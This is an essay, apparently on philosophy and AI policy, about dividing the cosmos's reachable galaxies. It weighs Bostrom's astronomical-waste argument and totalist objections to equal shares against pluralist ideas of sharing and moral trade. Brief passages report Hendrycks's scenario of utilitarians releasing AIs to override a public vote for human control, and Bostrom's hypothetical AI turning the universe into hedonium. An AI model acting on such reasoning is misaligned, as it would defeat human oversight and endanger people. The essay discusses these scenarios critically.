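# Astronomical waste and the totalist case against dividing the cosmos into equal shares

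## Equal shares of the cosmos and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy in the stars and galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could reach. Nobody can use them today, but if advanced AI brings a burst of technological progress, people may have to decide fairly soon who gets them. Writers on AI policy have begun to treat this as a practical question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, lists the allocation of "newly-valuable offworld resources" among the issues that will need new norms and laws. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which governments delay superintelligence by a decade, has a supplementary plan for governing space. A month later, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed a way to police distant settlements but left open what mix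 of democracy, markets and AI advice should decide how people use the resources there.

One simple proposal, equal shares, would give each living person the same claim on cosmic resources, to use as they choose. Nobody alive made the galaxies, so it is hard to see why anyone should start with a stronger claim to them than anyone else. Total utilitarians, or totalists, think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. They therefore worry that the owners might use their galaxies in ways that produce less wellbeing than some other use would. Much of the reasoning behind that worry goes back to *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

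### The size of a share

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calculated how much there is to divide. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth now will never reach most of the galaxies that telescopes can see. It can reach only those within 16.5 billion light-years, a region Ord calls the affectable universe. Using an estimate of the density of galaxies, he calculates that this region contains about 17.5 billion of them, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. Divided equally among some 8 billion people, that is about 2.5 galaxies each, or 2.2 without the rounding. Galaxies vary greatly in size, so stars may be a better unit. Ord estimates that the region has between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, or 125 billion to 12.5 trillion per person, compared with roughly 100 billion in the Milky Way.

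These figures are upper limits. The volume within reach grows with the cube of travel speed, so spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. That would be 20 million galaxies, or one for every 400 people, which still leaves each person with more than a hundred million stars. Ord also assumes the standard cosmological model, and his limits no longer hold if the expansion of space turns out not to accelerate.

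*If the stars were given out today*, an online essay, divides the same 20 billion galaxies in proportion to present wealth instead of equally. People worth less than $10,000, nearly two-fifths of the population covered, then get about 3% of a Milky Way each, while the 26 people worth more than $50 billion get around 5 million Milky Ways each. Equal shares might become similarly unequal if people can sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares such a scheme with the voucher privatization of Russian industry, in which ordinary citizens sold their shares cheaply and a few buyers gained control. The post proposes forbidding any transfer of the shares.

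Some people think the discussion is pointless. *On owning galaxies*, another online essay, argues that property rights rest on power, and that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to honor entries in human databases. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that property rights won't obviously survive, but that the possibility deserves attention as one scenario among many. The moral question matters either way, because any person or AI with the power to allocate galaxies could do it in better or worse ways.

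### Linear and satiable value

How much the division matters depends on how value grows with resources. Linear value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, without limit, so V(r) = k × r, where r is the quantity of resources and k is the value per unit. Satiable value gets close to its maximum with a small part of the available resources. For example, if V(r) = 1 − e^(−100r), where r is now the fraction of all cosmic resources, then one percent of the resources yields 63% of the possible value, and five percent yields more than 99%.

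On a natural assumption, total utilitarianism values resources linearly. If one galaxy can support a certain number of happy lives, a second galaxy like it can support as many again, and the totalist counts the second set at full weight. How much value each galaxy adds depends on what people do with it. A linear moral view therefore ranks highest the outcome in which all resources go to whichever use yields the most value per unit, according to that view. By contrast, someone who wants a comfortable home, good company and the survival of her native language has largely satiable aims, and 2.5 galaxies would be far more than she needs.

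### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom begins by noting that suns are already burning and nobody is using their light. An advanced civilization could have used that energy to support worthwhile lives, and he estimates how many.

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, which assumes advanced molecular nanotechnology, each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, for a total of 10⁵⁵. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a convincing environment for it would add little. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at the same time. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which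 Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a simulated brain would be a person, Bostrom gives a second estimate that counts biological humans instead. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. He also mentions a much higher figure from the astronomer Milan Ćirković, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but does not rely on it because it assumes that a civilization could put all the lost energy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

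The two estimates Bostrom relies on, 10³⁸ simulated people and 10²³ biological ones, differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. This does little harm to his argument because he needs only the premise that the number is huge, and both estimates are well below the physical limit. By Ord's count, the affectable universe contains at least a hundred million times as many stars as the supercluster. Bostrom kept to the smaller region partly because another civilization is more likely to have settled more distant regions first.

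### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom rejects the conclusion that utilitarians should focus on hastening settlement, because it doesn't account for the chance that settlement never happens. The conclusion seems natural at first because settling even one second sooner would create more lives than almost any charity could hope to save.

Suppose that the settled galaxies would produce value at a steady rate for T years. Delaying settlement by D years then loses the fraction D/T of the total value, while lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point gains one percent of it. The loss and the gain are equal when D = 0.01 × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and with T at just one billion the break-even delay is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore claims that a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and he reduces the utilitarian's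 instructions to "Minimize existential risk!" Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so for a totalist even a slight effect on the risk outweighs the effect on the date.

Later work on the cosmology strengthens the case for patience. According to Ord, three galaxies slip out of reach every year, about one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe, so losing one percent would take 50 million years. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, compares the two losses for a single decade. Delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The entry adds that most existential risk comes from new technologies, so speeding up technology would also change the risk.

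Ord applies the same reasoning to how well a civilization uses the galaxies it reaches. Waiting another year before setting out would be justified if it improved what the civilization accomplishes in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. This matters for any plan to divide the cosmos, because a division fixes who decides what happens in each galaxy.

### Views other than total utilitarianism

Bostrom holds that many people who reject utilitarianism should still regard the waste as enormous. They may think that a good life consists of meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. His argument applies to them unchanged if their view is aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist, and if it does not discount welfare merely because it comes later. They can also place some value on diversity, which extra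 population adds at a falling rate, and still reach a similar conclusion as long as "some significant component" of what they value is sufficiently aggregative. The same is true if they discount the future somewhat.

The relaxed version is less secure than it looks because it depends on what "significant" means. Suppose a person's values are part linear and part satiable. If she lets the linear part grow with the number of lives, it will outweigh everything else at the scale of galaxies, and she should agree with Bostrom. If she gives it a fixed tenth of the total weight and can satisfy the rest on Earth, losing all of space means losing a tenth of what she cares about. That loss is serious, but it should hardly govern all her choices. Someone whose values are entirely satiable loses almost nothing if distant stars go unused.

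Bostrom reaches a different result for person-affecting views. On the version he considers, people's obligations are primarily to those who exist now or will come to exist. The absence of people who never exist is no loss, so extinction is bad because of what it does to actual lives. If nobody now alive has a real chance of using cosmic resources, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the 6 billion people alive when he wrote. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk becomes one very important cause among several.

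Bostrom doubts, however, that people alive today have only a negligible chance of benefiting. Breakthroughs in life extension or a sudden technological leap might keep some of them alive long enough, and because technological forecasts have been so poor, he thinks it would be unwise to put the probability below about 1%. The person-affecting utilitarian therefore wants to avoid a catastrophe, but also wants technology to arrive before the people she cares about die of old age. These aims can conflict, so she has to weigh them against each other, whereas a totalist should always choose safety over speed.

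The strength of her reasons depends on how much good a vast quantity of resources could do for one person. Bostrom's paper comes closest to discussing individual shares here, but he leaves the question open. He observes that extra wealth today adds little once a person's basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But future technology might convert resources into greatly expanded minds and far longer lives, and it is not clear that those benefits would diminish in the same way. The LessWrong critique of the *AI 2040* epilogue argues that they might not. Extra floor space in a mansion quickly loses its value, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, and so could sustain something like a thousand times as many years of experience. If so, even a self-interested owner could benefit almost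 in proportion to the number of galaxies owned.

### From late use to bad use

*Astronomical Waste* concerns delay and extinction. Bostrom does not discuss dividing resources among people in it, equally or otherwise, and he turned to sharing only in later writing. He assumes that future lives would be worth living, because a civilization able to settle the supercluster could provide at least minimally good conditions. This assumption matters a good deal once many owners are involved, since owners who could provide those conditions might choose not to.

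Bostrom's argument bears on the question of division through his definition of existential risk, a term he introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002) and uses again in the 2003 paper. It covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition does not require any deaths. Humanity could survive and settle every galaxy on schedule, yet still realize only a small fraction of what it might have achieved. Later writers could therefore count badly used resources as waste, as well as unused ones.

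If people permanently devote one percent of the galaxies to something a totalist considers worthless, then on the totalist's view one percent of the attainable value is lost. By Ord's figures, a delay of 50 million years would lose about as much. One percent is presumably too little to count as a drastic curtailment, but a much larger fraction would count, and totalists object to equal shares because they think the fraction would be very large.

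The phrase "astronomical waste" has shifted in the same direction. The EA Forum entry observes that writers who use it to argue for attention to the long-term future typically mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delay. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the newer sense. Its three quoted examples, from Carl Shulman, Gwern Branwen and Siebe Rozendal, all concern extinction, which is expansion that fails outright. Other essays express the worry about flawed expansion more plainly. *The most important thing we'll ever do* warns that settlers could irreversibly replicate their moral errors across the universe and so lose nearly all future value. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, from February 2026, calls for as many of the accessible resources as possible to go to "creating moral goodness". By that standard, a galaxy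 full of contented people is partly wasted if its owners could have done much more good with it.

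## Why totalists think an equal split loses most of the value

An owner who fills her galaxies with contented people has not wasted them in any ordinary sense. To conclude that she has lost most of their value, and that people should therefore reject equal shares, a totalist needs four premises:

1. Value is linear in resources.
2. One use of resources yields more value per unit than any other.
3. The uses that most owners would choose yield much less per unit than the best use.
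4. Nobody's claim to a share is strong enough to outweigh the loss.

Totalists accept linearity almost by definition and give no independent weight to claims to a share, so the main question left among them is how much less valuable ordinary uses of resources are than the best use. People who aren't totalists can dispute all four premises.

### The formula

Let s be the share of resources put to the best use, and let r be the average value per unit of all other uses, relative to the best use. If the best use yields k units of value per unit of resources, and there are R units of resources, the most that anyone could achieve is kR. The share s yields skR and the remainder yields (1 − s)rkR. Dividing the sum by kR gives the fraction of achievable value realized:

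s + (1 − s)r

The argument that an equal split loses most of the value depends on how much worse the other uses are than the best one. Suppose 1% of the world's 8 billion people, or 80 million, choose the best use for their shares. If the other uses are a thousandth as good, the split realizes about 1.1% of the achievable value, nearly all of it from that 1% of owners. If the other uses are half as good, it realizes 50.5%. Doubling the number of owners who choose the best use nearly doubles the total in the first case but adds only half a percentage point in the second.

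A galaxy can have a low r and still be a good place to live. Bostrom's two estimates, for example, imply that the same stars could support 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones. If simulated lives count equally, an owner who settles only biological humans supports about a quadrillionth of the lives she could have supported, however happy her settlers are. If simulations feel nothing, settling biological humans is by far the better use. But r can also fall below zero, because some owners might create more suffering than happiness. With s at 1%, an average of about −0.01 elsewhere would cancel all the good from the best use.

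### Why r might be small

*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues in detail that most uses fall far short of the best. It discusses whole futures rather than individual shares. On its scale, extinction has a value of 0, and a future that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well has a value of 1. A guaranteed future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. The essay calls any future worth more than 0.5 a mostly-great future.

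Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. If this future is worth less than 0.5, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that this is hard to believe, but conclude that the common-sense utopia probably does fall short of 0.5.

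Part of the case rests on the size of the cosmos. On a linear view, even an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Equal shares could largely avoid this problem because every galaxy would have an owner, although owners with modest wants might leave most of their galaxies unused. The rest of the case is about quality and bears more directly on r.

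Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that one very low score makes the total low. Their example has six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. In a simple model with five factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1, the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of outcomes fall below 0.034, and the top 0.1% exceed 0.48.

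The model probably exaggerates the difficulty because it treats the factors as independent. A society careful enough to get one of them right is more likely to get the others right too. If all five always took the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, about five times as high as if they were independent, but still well short of a mostly-great future.

They argue more systematically by sorting moral views into fussy and easygoing ones. On a fussy view, very few likely futures are mostly great, perhaps fewer than 1% of those in which humanity survives and people try no harder than today to bring about whatever is best. On an easygoing view, many are. Linear views are fussy because they imply that a future is mostly great only if people use almost all the accessible resources and use them in almost exactly the right way.

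The second requirement follows from how linear views add up value. Each parcel of resources contributes its value regardless of what happens elsewhere, so there must be some most efficient arrangement of matter and energy, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that the arrangement could be as large as a planet that lasts for epochs, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. An owner who uses galaxies inefficiently can make up for it by using more of them if value is satiable, but not if value is linear, because the extra galaxies could also have gone to the best use.

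How much a totalist loses from an equal split depends on how much better the best use of resources is than the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are many times better than the rest, as with wealth, city sizes and scientific citations. They also cite extreme experiences, such as the moments of joy that Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky said seemed worth years of ordinary life, though both were probably exaggerating somewhat. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If intensity follows a power law, such frequent gaps imply a very heavy tail. But people may be poor at judging such ratios, and an experience twice as intense need not be twice as valuable.

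Another argument relies on uncertainty alone. Someone who is unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should average over the possibilities, and that average has a fat tail too. This gives her reason to expect that the best use is extraordinarily good, but it is weaker evidence about what owners would choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially no value, but most of those are arrangements of matter that nobody would want. Owners with good advice would presumably pick from a much better set. For r to be as low as 0.001, even their considered choices must have only a thousandth of the value of the best use. That is plausible if the best minds would be very unlike human ones, but much less plausible if flourishing human lives are already close to the best possible.

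They worry that an equal split would give many shares to people who have no use for them, would squander them, or would do harm with them. They also worry about letting the first to arrive keep what they claim, because that could leave almost everything in a few hands. Whatever the allocation, they expect some moral views to regard it as a catastrophe.

### Minds designed for wellbeing

The use a totalist considers best depends on what wellbeing is. If it consists of pleasant experience, the best use may be to build vast numbers of minds that feel intense pleasure, each using as little matter and energy as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill credit Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, with introducing the term "hedonium" for the most efficient arrangement of this kind. A galaxy of such minds might be nearly worthless if wellbeing also requires friendship, understanding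 or achievement, but if only experience matters, it would be a huge waste to fill a galaxy with people leading rich and varied lives instead.

Writers who discuss these minds mostly analyze the idea rather than recommend it. Moorhouse and MacAskill present both possibilities and decline to say which is right. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks discusses a paper by Shulman and Bostrom on "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. As Hendrycks describes it, they argue that a world populated by such minds would contain much more total wellbeing. But they do not propose giving these minds everything, and they describe a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of resources. A person can also accept that one world has a larger total than another without being a totalist.

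Other writers hold the underlying moral view. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) defends the theory that people should maximize the balance of pleasure over pain. The blogger Bentham's bulldog also calls himself a utilitarian in *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*. But the theory alone does not determine the best use of the cosmos, because it leaves open which physical systems can feel pleasure and how much. Hendrycks quotes a fairly modest claim from Peter Singer that a sentient AI would need a moral status at least like that of animals.

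### Claims and fairness

Even if r is close to zero, it may be wrong to override people's claims for the sake of a larger total. Critics of utilitarianism, most famously the philosopher John Rawls, argue that it doesn't account for the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later because the same person experiences both. But when a society takes from one person to benefit another, the gain does not compensate the person who loses. The economist Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, makes the related complaint that if the aim is to maximize the total, it doesn't matter who gets to be happy. His examples include the utility monster, an insatiable person who gets more and more while everyone else nearly starves.

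Spare galaxies are an easier case for the totalist than food. Smith observes that Elon Musk would hardly notice losing a billion dollars, and that the money could change the lives of 10,000 working-class people. A totalist could say the same about someone who has 2.5 galaxies but needs only a small part of one.

But Musk's money would go to people who already exist, while the totalist wants to reserve galaxies for minds that nobody has created yet. If the equal split goes ahead, those minds will never exist, so they will never have a claim against it. Someone who thinks morality consists of answering people's claims can therefore accept that the split loses 99% of the achievable value and still think it wrongs nobody.

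The owners' claims also have limits. An owner can say that she is as entitled to galaxies as anyone else. That is a good reason not to give her share to a neighbor, but a weaker reason to reject a rule that leaves everyone with plenty and reserves the rest for a common purpose. The totalist's premise about claims is therefore easier to defend against people who want whole galaxies than against people who want enough to live well.

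### Whether huge sums count linearly

Linearity has uncomfortable results even when no one has a competing claim. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia in the solar system to a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly more valuable. One natural response is to put an upper limit on value.

They doubt that a limit on value helps as much as it seems to. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity can change the total value only slightly. Over such a small range a curve is nearly a straight line, so the view is linear in practice. The view avoids this only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough to reach.

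Even then, it matters how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it counts them separately, with a limit on each, and one star system of good lives gets more than halfway to the upper limit. If the view treats good and bad alike, one star system of bad lives gets more than halfway to the lower limit. The affectable universe has about 10²² stars, so misusing one part in 10²² of the resources is enough to prevent a mostly-great future. Under equal shares, one person among 8 billion could do that by misusing about a trillionth of her share. Someone who holds this view may therefore fear an equal split even more than a totalist does, although her remedy would be a ban on cruelty rather than a single best use.

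A mostly great future is much easier to reach on a view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view lets tiny changes matter too much. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balance some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one utopian star system takes the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. This is strange, but hardly stranger than the linear view's preference for a 0.001% chance of perfection over a guaranteed utopia. People who find that preference harder to accept can reasonably choose the view with a limit.

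Many people will be unsure which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, which is unbounded. The average is 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future. This assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. On the methods of comparison that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, the difference is larger on the unbounded view, so that view has more weight in the result. But they think such comparisons are too difficult to support a firm conclusion.

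### Hendrycks on extinction

Hendrycks thinks the totalist argument is dangerous. If AIs can feel more pleasure per watt than humans and can become far more numerous, utilitarianism implies that they should get the resources even when humans lose out. He argues that many influential people at AI companies lean toward utilitarianism, and that some of them might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs, even if they don't want humans to die out. In one of his scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in control, and utilitarians who see this as a permanent loss of value release AIs that share their goals.

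The formula supports his account of how a totalist would rank the options. If an equal split realizes 1.1% of the achievable value, then a 2% chance of devoting everything to the best use, with extinction otherwise, has a higher expected value. If r is 0.5, the gamble has a higher expected value only if its chance of success exceeds 50.5%. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, someone can consider a gamble more valuable and still think it wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf. A strict utilitarian cannot appeal to such a principle, though she may have practical reasons for caution.

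Hendrycks has less evidence about what people at the companies would do. He lists two marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's staff to effective altruism, and cites Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior. The 10% figure is one researcher's estimate, and social ties reveal little about how anyone would act in an emergency. Torres (2026) raises a similar concern in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, that companies will persuade policymakers to grant AIs moral standing, creating a pretext for neglecting human needs.

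In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion of Hendrycks's essay, one commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. A utilitarian can also favor human control because AIs might have no wellbeing, or might suffer. Another commenter added that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximize anyone's wellbeing, so even people who want a cosmos of happy AIs must first work out how to give AIs the right goals. These are good reasons for a totalist to be careful at present, since galaxies run by machines that feel nothing would have no value to her. Hendrycks fears the situation in which she becomes confident that the AIs would be happy, and these reasons would then matter less.

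The commenters also disputed his ethical views. One accused him of rejecting impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusions, and noted that slave owners would have disliked them too. Hendrycks prefers a theory called eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. According to a commenter, the paper on eigenism gives a family dog about 75% as much moral weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. If so, eigenism's results are not much closer to common sense than totalism's.

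### Whether the argument recommends seizing power

If only one use of the galaxies is any good and few other people will choose it, a totalist might conclude that she should try to control as many galaxies as possible. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this inference for most people. They compare a world in which people's moral views hardly converge, even after careful reflection, with one in which a reasonably large fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would come to share the correct view and act on it.

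In the world without convergence, someone might hold a billionth of all power while the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she held all power. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply her power by a hundred. The future would then achieve a millionth of that value, a gain of about one part in a million.

Suppose that, in the world with convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 adds 10% of that, again one part in a million of the possible value. Raising the 10% figure by one part in a million adds nearly as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devotes her life to these problems can achieve more than either of these increases, so she should mostly act as though convergence is possible.

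They grant that being certain values will not converge would be an argument for seeking power, though they think other considerations may count against it. MacAskill also focuses on the world with convergence because he expects to care less about cosmic outcomes if reflection does not lead people to the same values. The authors call this reason much more debatable, and a committed totalist need not share it.

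The formula suggests another reason for restraint. If one ruler controls everything and has a probability p of choosing the best use, the expected fraction of value is p + (1 − p)r. An equal split realizes the same fraction when a fraction p of owners choose the best use. On a linear view, concentrating power therefore gains nothing in expectation unless the ruler is more likely to choose the best use than the average owner. A totalist may well believe that she is, but so may people with other views who are also considering concentrating power.

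The numerical argument is weakest for the people best placed to take control. Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for anyone who could enormously multiply her own power. A hundredfold increase is a generous assumption for an ordinary person, but the head of a leading AI company or a major government might have a 1% chance of gaining nearly everything. In the world without convergence, that chance would be worth about one part in a hundred, or ten thousand times the gain in the example. That person would need another reason to hold back, such as doubt about her own judgment or respect for other people's claims.

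## Why pluralists think sharing costs little

A totalist with a real chance of taking nearly everything might also hold back because she would lose so little by sharing. This is the main reply from pluralists, who want several moral views to have a share of the cosmos. If most people's values are largely satiable, a tiny part of cosmic resources would give them nearly everything they want. A totalist can give up that part and still put almost all the galaxies to the use she considers best.

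### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Digital super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they suggest, C may be over 90% as good as A. The first figure follows from linearity, but the second is a guess about what people want. The guess is more plausible because the human share would be enormous. By Ord's count, 0.01% of the affectable universe contains between 12.5 million and 1.25 billion stars for each person alive.

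Shulman and Bostrom defend sharing while accepting that ordinary uses of resources are inefficient. They describe nine ways in which digital minds could get more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, some of which apply on almost any theory of wellbeing. A digital mind might need less energy, or think thousands of times faster, fitting more experience into a year. It might also feel pleasures more intense than any human has felt. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution probably favored the capacity for extreme pain more than the capacity for extreme pleasure. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance. It would also be a coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient. Someone can therefore accept the totalist's premise that most owners would choose relatively poor uses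 and still favor policy C.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman gives figures that show how little energy a comfortable life requires. Humanity uses about 10¹³ watts, while about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% or 10% of that sunlight would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers were as efficient as brains, a million watts could power the equivalent of 50,000 of them. Shulman values their work at more than $50 billion a year at the wages of today's skilled professionals. The rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. On these figures, giving everyone alive a million watts would take about a fifty-billionth of the sun's output.

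Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for policies that people with very different values would have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming. One of their proposals is "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. As summarized in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, an online summary that uses the paper's earlier title, the idea is that a rich enough civilization could satisfy many values by giving each some small weight. It could guarantee everyone an income, give all animals at least minimally good lives, and preserve works of art. According to the notes, 0.00001% of GDP might be enough to pay every human $40,000 a year. That would require an economy tens of millions of times as large as today's, which seems possible if people can use most of the sun's energy.

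All these figures concern comfort and security. Someone who wants to live for trillions of years, or to have a galaxy's worth of descendants, would not be 90% satisfied with a small share.

### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom suggested an even smaller concession in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI discovering that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and converting the accessible universe into hedonium. Human brains are not the most efficient source of pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom says he would be inclined to set aside one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years, and let the AI use about a hundred billion others to maximize pleasure. He thinks this preference is consistent with "placing great weight on morality", though not with always putting morality first.

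Ord more recently counted 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the preserve would take one part in 20 billion of what the utilitarian could reach. Three galaxies move out of reach every year, so she would lose about as much by setting out four months late.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), objects that the fraction is irrelevant because the preserve changes only what happens in the Milky Way, not the hedonium elsewhere. Choosing the preserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If utilitarianism is true, that choice would be far worse than any other immoral act in human history. Häggström suggests that pointing to the fraction may be like excusing a murder because 7 billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that someone who acts on it is giving morality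 great weight.

Häggström is right about linear views. A totalist who is certain of her view and certain to get her way has no reason to make even a tiny concession. She needs something in return, though not much, because she gives up little by sharing.

### Moral trade

A totalist could, for example, get other people's galaxies. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people would be content with a common-sense utopia and a smaller group is totalist. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the totalists get all the other galaxies. Each group considers this nearly as good as possible, and they might reach it by trading even if one group started with much less than the other.

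This is a moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that each side judges an improvement. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob starts recycling, which matters a lot to Annie, and in return she stops littering, which matters a lot to him. The term comes from Ord's paper *Moral Trade* (2015), but Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) quotes a similar proposal Ord made in 2008. He proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organization that did this. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and that some donors may care more about showing their loyalties than about changing policy.

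Trade could greatly improve on an equal split. In the earlier example, 1% of owners choose the totalists' best use, other uses are a thousandth as good, and the split realizes about 1.1% of the achievable value. If everyone starts with an equal share of every region, the totalists also own 1% of the Milky Way, or about a billion stars. If everyone else cares only about the Milky Way, they lose nothing by trading all their distant galaxies for those stars, and the totalists then realize almost all of the achievable value. In practice, the size of this gain depends on how hard the other owners bargain and whether they find their own uses for distant galaxies.

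Moorhouse and MacAskill list other differences that would leave room for trade even in a technologically mature society. Some groups might want rocky planets in the habitable zones of their stars, or especially beautiful regions of space. Some might want resources soon, to benefit people now alive, while others don't mind waiting. Groups might also differ in their attitudes to risk, which would matter if nobody can find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Someone with satiable values will want a safe home, but a totalist cares only about the expected total, so she could trade safe galaxies for a larger number of doubtful ones.

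Pluralists expect superintelligent AI to help by searching for deals and making contracts reliable between parties who don't trust each other. Better forecasts might eliminate trades that depend on different expectations, as many trades between investors do, but differences in values would remain.

Two groups can also benefit from a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores highly on both their views. Suppose one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, and both views are linear. If each group takes half the galaxies, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they instead fill every galaxy with minds that are blissful and wise, and such minds score 80% on each view, each group gets 80%. A hybrid is better for both groups than an even split whenever it scores above 50% on each view. There may be no such hybrid if the most efficient kind of bliss leaves no room for wisdom.

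### Near and distant resources

Location may be the most useful of these differences. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman observes that someone who traveled to a sufficiently distant galaxy could never return to Earth, because space would have expanded too much in the meantime. Hardly anyone has a selfish use for such a place. He expects other concerns to matter more there, such as beauty, the environment, having many descendants, or making the world better from an impartial point of view. These concerns are fairly weak in everyday life. People give much less to charity than they vote to pay in taxes, and Shulman thinks people might likewise decide politically how to allocate distant galaxies.

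Some writers have proposed dividing all cosmic resources by distance. Earth and the nearest stars would be used for everyday values such as family, friendship and tradition. Regions farther out would go to people who want radically different bodies or digital lives, and the most distant galaxies would serve the goals of abstract moral theories. Suppose one group places 99% of its value on the near region and 1% on the far region, and another group does the reverse. If they split both regions evenly, each group gets 50% of what it wants. If each takes the region it prefers, each gets 99%. Many people hold both kinds of values, so the arrangement could also resolve conflicts within a single person. Dividing resources by distance is also safer for ordinary people than dividing them by time, because if Earth were reserved for everyday values for only the first million years, it would eventually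 go to the totalists.

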